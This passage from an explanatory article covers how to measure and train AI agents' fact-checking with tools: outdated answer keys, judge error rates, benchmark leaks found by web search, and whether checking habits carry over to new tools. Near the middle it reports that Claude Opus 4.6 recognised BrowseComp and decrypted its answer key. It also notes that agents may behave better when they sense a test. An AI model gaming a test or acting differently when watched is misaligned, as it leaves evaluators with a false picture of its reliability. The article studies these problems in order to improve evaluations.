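For the first two, a rule is cheaper than training, works with a model that the developer can't retrain, and still applies after the developer switches models. For the birth year, the software would need an estimate of $p$, such as one from a probe.

Asking the agent to list the answers it considers possible doesn't fully solve the problem with images. In the tabletop games used by Sin and colleagues, untrained models had already narrowed their list to one answer in 38% to 72% of the cases where they answered too early. A rule based on the list would have allowed those answers. Training is therefore more useful where only the agent sees the evidence, or where the difficult part is deciding where to look.

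Bronder's rule is also limited because it acts on the final answer, which is too late if the agent has already deleted a folder or built ten steps on a false assumption. A developer could apply a similar rule before each irreversible action if the software can identify which facts make the action safe. Keeping the rule after training makes sense for claims with very high stakes, because a trained agent will still miss some checks.

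### What can spoil the results

Outdated reference answers penalize agents for checking. If a test's answer key still lists last year's prime minister, the test marks an agent wrong for looking up the current one and right for relying on an equally outdated memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* avoids this problem by using facts that don't change or questions that name a date, such as who was president of the United States in 1995. But agents most need to check facts that change, so a test of checking should include some. The developer can store a date and a source with each answer and look the answers up again just before running the test.

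Some answer keys are wrong from the start, and *SimpleQA Verified* exists partly because the original SimpleQA contained incorrect answers. A developer can find many such errors by reviewing the questions where several agents searched and gave the same answer, but the key has a different one.

Models that judge answers make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues compared their judge with people on only 100 examples, most of which had the same label, so the comparison reveals little about how well the judge recognizes the rarer one. Judge errors matter most when the problem being measured is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If the true rate of unsupported claims is $r$, the judge will report

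$$0.90\,r + 0.05\,(1-r)$$

An agent with a true rate of 6% would appear to have a rate of about 10%, and one that never made an unsupported claim would appear to have a rate of 5%. A developer who knows the judge's two error rates from a sample graded by people can calculate the true rate by subtracting 0.05 from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.85. This correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both agents, which may not hold if one writes longer or more persuasive answers. Judge errors also affected *HalluHard*, but Bronder avoided them by using a program as the judge, which was possible because the answers it graded had a fixed format.

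An agent with web access may find the test itself online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with six sets of medical questions. They looked for links to sites that host tests, compared the text of each page with the question, and had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer. The agent could find the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA.

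When the main agent in the study found a MedMCQA answer this way, it was right 97.5% of the time. When it found only links to sites related to the test, it was right 84.4% of the time. Leaks may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of questions could differ in difficulty. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of only 149 questions. Their detector found only 83.3% of the leaks on the one dataset where they could measure this, so they probably missed some leaks elsewhere too.

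Finding an answer on a web page is fine in everyday use, but in a test, a leak makes $q$ look higher than it would be for questions nobody has posted. As a result, too many questions get the label "needs a check". Wang and colleagues recommend keeping test material out of the agent's reach, publishing search logs, and using private or newly generated questions. Invented facts in a private collection of documents can't leak or go out of date, though they may make the need for a search too obvious.

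Models can also recognize a test from its style. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later found 11 problems in one BrowseComp run that the model had solved in unintended ways. After the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

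An agent may check more often when it recognizes that it is being tested, in which case the test will underestimate how many checks it misses in normal use. To guard against this, evaluators can build test questions from real requests and mix them into ordinary tasks. They can also compare the results with a sample of real logs, although those logs rarely come with reference answers.

### Whether checking habits carry over

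An agent may check well with the tools it used in training but badly with others, and its habits can vary by subject. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but skipped most of the searches it needed, so testing it only on arithmetic would suggest that it should be discouraged from using tools.

Some of the best evidence that training carries over to new tasks comes from Sin and colleagues, whose agents trained on puzzles and then gathered much more evidence in simulated kitchens. The result was weaker on the picture puzzles in Pro-Worlds, where the trained agents still gave 84% to 90% of their answers before they had sufficient evidence. They used 29 to 34 of the 35 allowed moves on average, but only about one move in twenty revealed anything useful. A program that knew the exact probabilities solved every game, taking 14.7 moves on average. The agents had learned to keep searching without learning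 where to search, so a test should distinguish poor searching from stopping too soon.

The amount of training data affected carry-over more than it affected the tasks the agents had trained on. In one experiment, Sin and colleagues trained the same model with either 1,200 or 300 sampled situations per phase:

| Test | 300 situations | 1,200 situations |
|---|---|---|
| New levels of the training games | 35.3% | 36.2% |
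| Pro-Worlds | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| Simulated kitchens | 55.5% | 61.2% |

A developer who tested only on new levels of the training games would have seen almost no benefit from the extra data. Scores varied by up to four points between training runs, and the gaps on the other tests are only slightly larger than that, so repeating the experiment might give different results.

Two other studies from 2026 gave trained agents a tool they had not used before. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, an agent that had trained only with search received a tool for zooming in on images. Its accuracy on visual questions rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, and its calls fell from 1.68 to 1.29 per question. This is encouraging because an agent that had only learned to call tools often would probably have made more calls. But a zoom tool is useful for visual questions, so some of the improvement might have occurred without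 the training.

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tests how reliably agents trained with Python, web search and a zoom tool use a new image-search tool. On the first attempt, an agent trained with the paper's proposed method used the new tool more reliably than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The proposed method exposes the agent to more varied outcomes of its tool calls. The paper limits this conclusion to one benchmark and one new tool.

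Research on general tool use also suggests that carry-over to new tools is limited. This matters for checking, which neither *SEAL* nor *Toolcompass* studied, because an agent can't check anything with a tool it can't operate. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on one set of tools changed average scores on tasks with new tools by only about one point. A method that adapted the training tasks to the agent gained two to four times as much, though the scores remained low. *Toolcompass* (2026) offers a possible explanation. After training with GRPO, a model's internal representations grouped tool calls mainly by application rather than by function, so the model might represent searching a mailbox and searching a calendar as unrelated actions.

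Sun and colleagues trained probes on three of the five kinds of task in a category such as calculation, and found that the probes worked almost as well on the other two. The researchers did not report a similar test across categories, so a probe trained on calculations may not detect which facts a model doesn't know.

A developer can directly test whether training carries over by setting aside one subject and one tool beforehand, then comparing the agent's missed and needless checks on them before and after training. If missed checks fall and needless checks stay about the same, the agent has become better at deciding when to check, but if missed checks fall and needless checks rise, it may just have become more likely to call tools.
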